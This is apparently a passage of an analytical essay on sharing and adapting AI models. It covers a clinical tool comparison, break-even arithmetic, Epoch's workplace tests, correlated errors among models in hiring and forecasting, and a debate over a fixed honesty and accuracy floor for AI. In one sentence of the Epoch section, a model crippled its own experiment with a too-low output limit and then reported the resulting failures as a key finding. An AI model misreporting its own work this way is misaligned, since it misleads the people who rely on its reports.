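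On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won and lost about equally often, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more often than it won. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of verification and source quality. Its lead was largest on source quality, at 39 points.

Some features of the study favoured the specialist, OpenEvidence. The questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. Doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by less. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. Length may explain part of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answers were usually the shorter ones and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain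 OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

Researchers still dispute whether general models or specialised clinical tools are better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a paper from the same year which found that general models outperform specialised tools on medical benchmarks, and a reply arguing that the limited choice of benchmarks constrains this conclusion. Exam questions have fixed answers and reward broad knowledge. A doctor with a patient waiting also cares whether the answer cites a good source and is easy to check, and the specialised tool's developers had worked on both.

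Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to substantial engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. A company can do such work on top of a general model, so the result is compatible with training once and adapting, but it gives some reason to doubt that adaptation is cheap. If each adaptation cost 40,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point in the illustrative calculation would rise from 205 tasks to about 1,000.

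Lost quality has the same effect as a higher price. Let $F$ be the cost of shared training, $b$ the cost of a bespoke model, $a$ the cost of an adaptation and $q$ the value that a user loses because the adapted model is worse than a bespoke one. Sharing then pays when

$$n > \frac{F}{b - a - q}.$$

With the original figures and a loss of 20,000 per task, sharing breaks even at 345 tasks. If the loss reaches 49,000, sharing never breaks even. *PsychiatryBench* suggests that $q$ is sometimes negative, in which case sharing breaks even at fewer tasks.

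Evidence from robotics supports training a policy for each group of similar users. In the exoskeleton simulations, these group policies outperformed both a shared policy and individual ones. With more data from each person, the individual policies might have done best, as happened with the ward that had 10,000 patients.

### Needs outside the model's range

A general model's average score is weak evidence of whether it can meet a particular need. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index would pick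 the model with the lower software engineering score.

Epoch also tests models on its own employees' work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to a human employee, and a model's score is the percentage of them it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task.

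GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in October 2026. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work from an employee. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't check the set-up would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the rest of the report was good.

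Epoch's November test included newer models from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular employer's work unaided.

These tasks come from one small research organisation, and the same models might do better or worse at another employer's tasks, so users have good reason to test models on their own work. A failed task also doesn't prove that the model can't be made to do it, since a better prompt or some fine-tuning might have succeeded. In earlier experiments, a short search found better policies in the simulated robots than the standard formula had selected.

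The range of tasks models can do is also growing. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement or picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one despite having plenty of examples to follow. Adaptation by example is therefore least dependable for the people who most need it, those whose wishes are hard to put into words.

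### When everyone shares the same mistakes

A model can serve each user well and still do harm because so many people rely on it. Suppose three employers screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a given qualified applicant is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10%.

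| Out of 10,000 qualified applicants | Independent screeners | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| People whom all three wrongly reject | 10 | 1,000 |

The average error is the same in both columns, so no employer would notice the difference by checking its own results. The harm arises because an applicant needs only one acceptance. If a qualified person needed all three approvals, for instance to open a business, sharing would help, because they would succeed 90% of the time with a shared model and 73% with independent screeners.

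Employers have little incentive to prevent this. In the illustrative sum, an employer can adapt an existing shared model for 1,000 instead of paying 50,000 for its own, while the shared mistakes harm the applicants. Employers can lose too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

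Using different companies' models removes only part of the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, using 71 models from one leaderboard and 349 from another. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% of the time on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement rates of 33% and 13%.

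Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, so adapted copies of one model are unlikely to give independent results. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. An employer could therefore choose a different model without losing accuracy, but employers who all pick from the top few language models will get less variety than the number of model developers suggests.

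Later studies measured the correlation in forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran groups of agents that used the same model on 50 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.68. If $n$ forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For ten copies, this gives about 1.4, and even a million copies would count for less than 1.5. In a simulated market, ten copies were right 67.6% of the time and a single one 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the extra nine copies clearly brought no large benefit.

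*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate how much the models share flaws, because the study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If two forecasters both correctly give 50% for every toss of a fair coin, their errors match perfectly although neither has made a mistake. Some of the questions may also have appeared in the models' training data.

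*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each of two models gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If one ignores difficulty, independent models should both be right or both be wrong on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of questions. But these two would match on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, even if they shared no influences or training data.

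Kim and colleagues' measure avoids some of this by counting only questions that both models got wrong. It can't avoid all of it, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and independent models would tend to choose them too. But the source of the agreement hardly matters to an applicant. Someone whose CV every model misjudges gets rejected everywhere, whether the models learned the mistake from the same data or the CV is hard to read.

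To study how the correlation affects a job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs for 30 jobs. In one simulation, up to 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ of applicants would have got no interview. With randomly chosen language models, around 20% got none. If every employer used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter. Some of these applicants may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for the job.

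In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues gave each of 30 employers one job to fill, since employers usually keep making offers until they fill their vacancies. The people who were hired did best when all the employers used the same model, because the top candidates received many offers and could choose the employer they liked most. Using a single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random.

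Among the language-model markets, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, since the applicants whom human raters judged best were less likely to be hired. Employers did best with each company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Correlated errors are therefore a drawback to weigh against a model's quality.

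Shared mistakes cause more trouble when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues graded weaker models against the answers of accurate ones. The graders overestimated the weaker models' accuracy because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. Adding more graders may not help. In Feng and colleagues' study, three language models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others very differently, and the combined rankings of all three had almost no correlation with the doctors' rankings.

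The money saved by sharing could pay for some protection. In the illustrative calculation with 500 tasks, sharing saves 14.5 million, enough to pay for separately built second models for 290 of them. Where a wrongful rejection is serious, human review may be a better use of the money, because a second language model could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

### Which differences to serve

Even if a developer can adapt a model to a preference, doing so may not be right. Distortion, the measure of lost utility in chatbot training, treats every preference as worth satisfying. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that some preferences are not worth satisfying, and that AI should have a fixed minimum standard that no user's or country's preferences can lower.

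Their floor is competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints that a model may not break to get a better result. For instance, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not exaggerate how likely a treatment is to work so that a patient keeps taking it, even if the lie would improve the patient's health. If no helpful answer meets the constraints, the model should refuse.

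Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt freely, both in form, such as language and politeness, and on real disagreements about values, such as how to weigh a career against family duties. A model should give short answers or use a warm tone for users who want that, but it should not help anyone with a bribe, even where bribery is common.

They cite surveys to show the problem is widespread. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. UNICEF has estimated that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary. A model that reproduced local opinion would give parents and officials advice that its developer publicly condemns.

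Pluralists want AI to reflect people's varied values, and most of them accept some limits. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who set out the main varieties of pluralism, already allow for safety restrictions and exclude hateful answers. The disagreement is mainly about where the limits come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose standards that everyone affected would negotiate. Others object that Kazeev and Phan's floor is the product of one culture, presented as neutral, and that it lacks democratic legitimacy.

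Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of the floor depends on something other than opinion. The accuracy of a statement can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice can be judged by its results. They add that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that people who hold such views could endorse it again in a negotiation. In their view, training on people's ratings is no more democratic, because it reflects whichever people the developer happened to pay.

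The reply works well for questions of fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe, but less well for some of the cases that motivate the floor. Suppose a parent asks how to use physical punishment to make a child obey. Accuracy and honesty require the model to mention the evidence of harm. But physical punishment at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's goal, which here is obedience, so their four commitments don't clearly rule out the advice. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on answers that are lawful but harmful, but deciding what counts as harmful means weighing the child's interests against the parent's wishes. Pluralists can fairly say that this is a value judgement and that the developer shouldn't make it alone.

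Developers currently make most of these judgements by choosing training data, raters and default behaviour. Governments make some too. European law can require search engines to leave certain information about a person out of their results, and some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers obey orders to omit information as narrowly as the law allows and tell users about the omission. When a law compels false statements, a developer must either violate the floor or leave the market, and companies have done both.

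They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already shape what developers aim for. But few ordinary users have a say in any of those, and a right to object is weaker than a vote. A pluralist could accept the floor on accuracy and honesty and still insist that the people who live with the remaining limits help set them.
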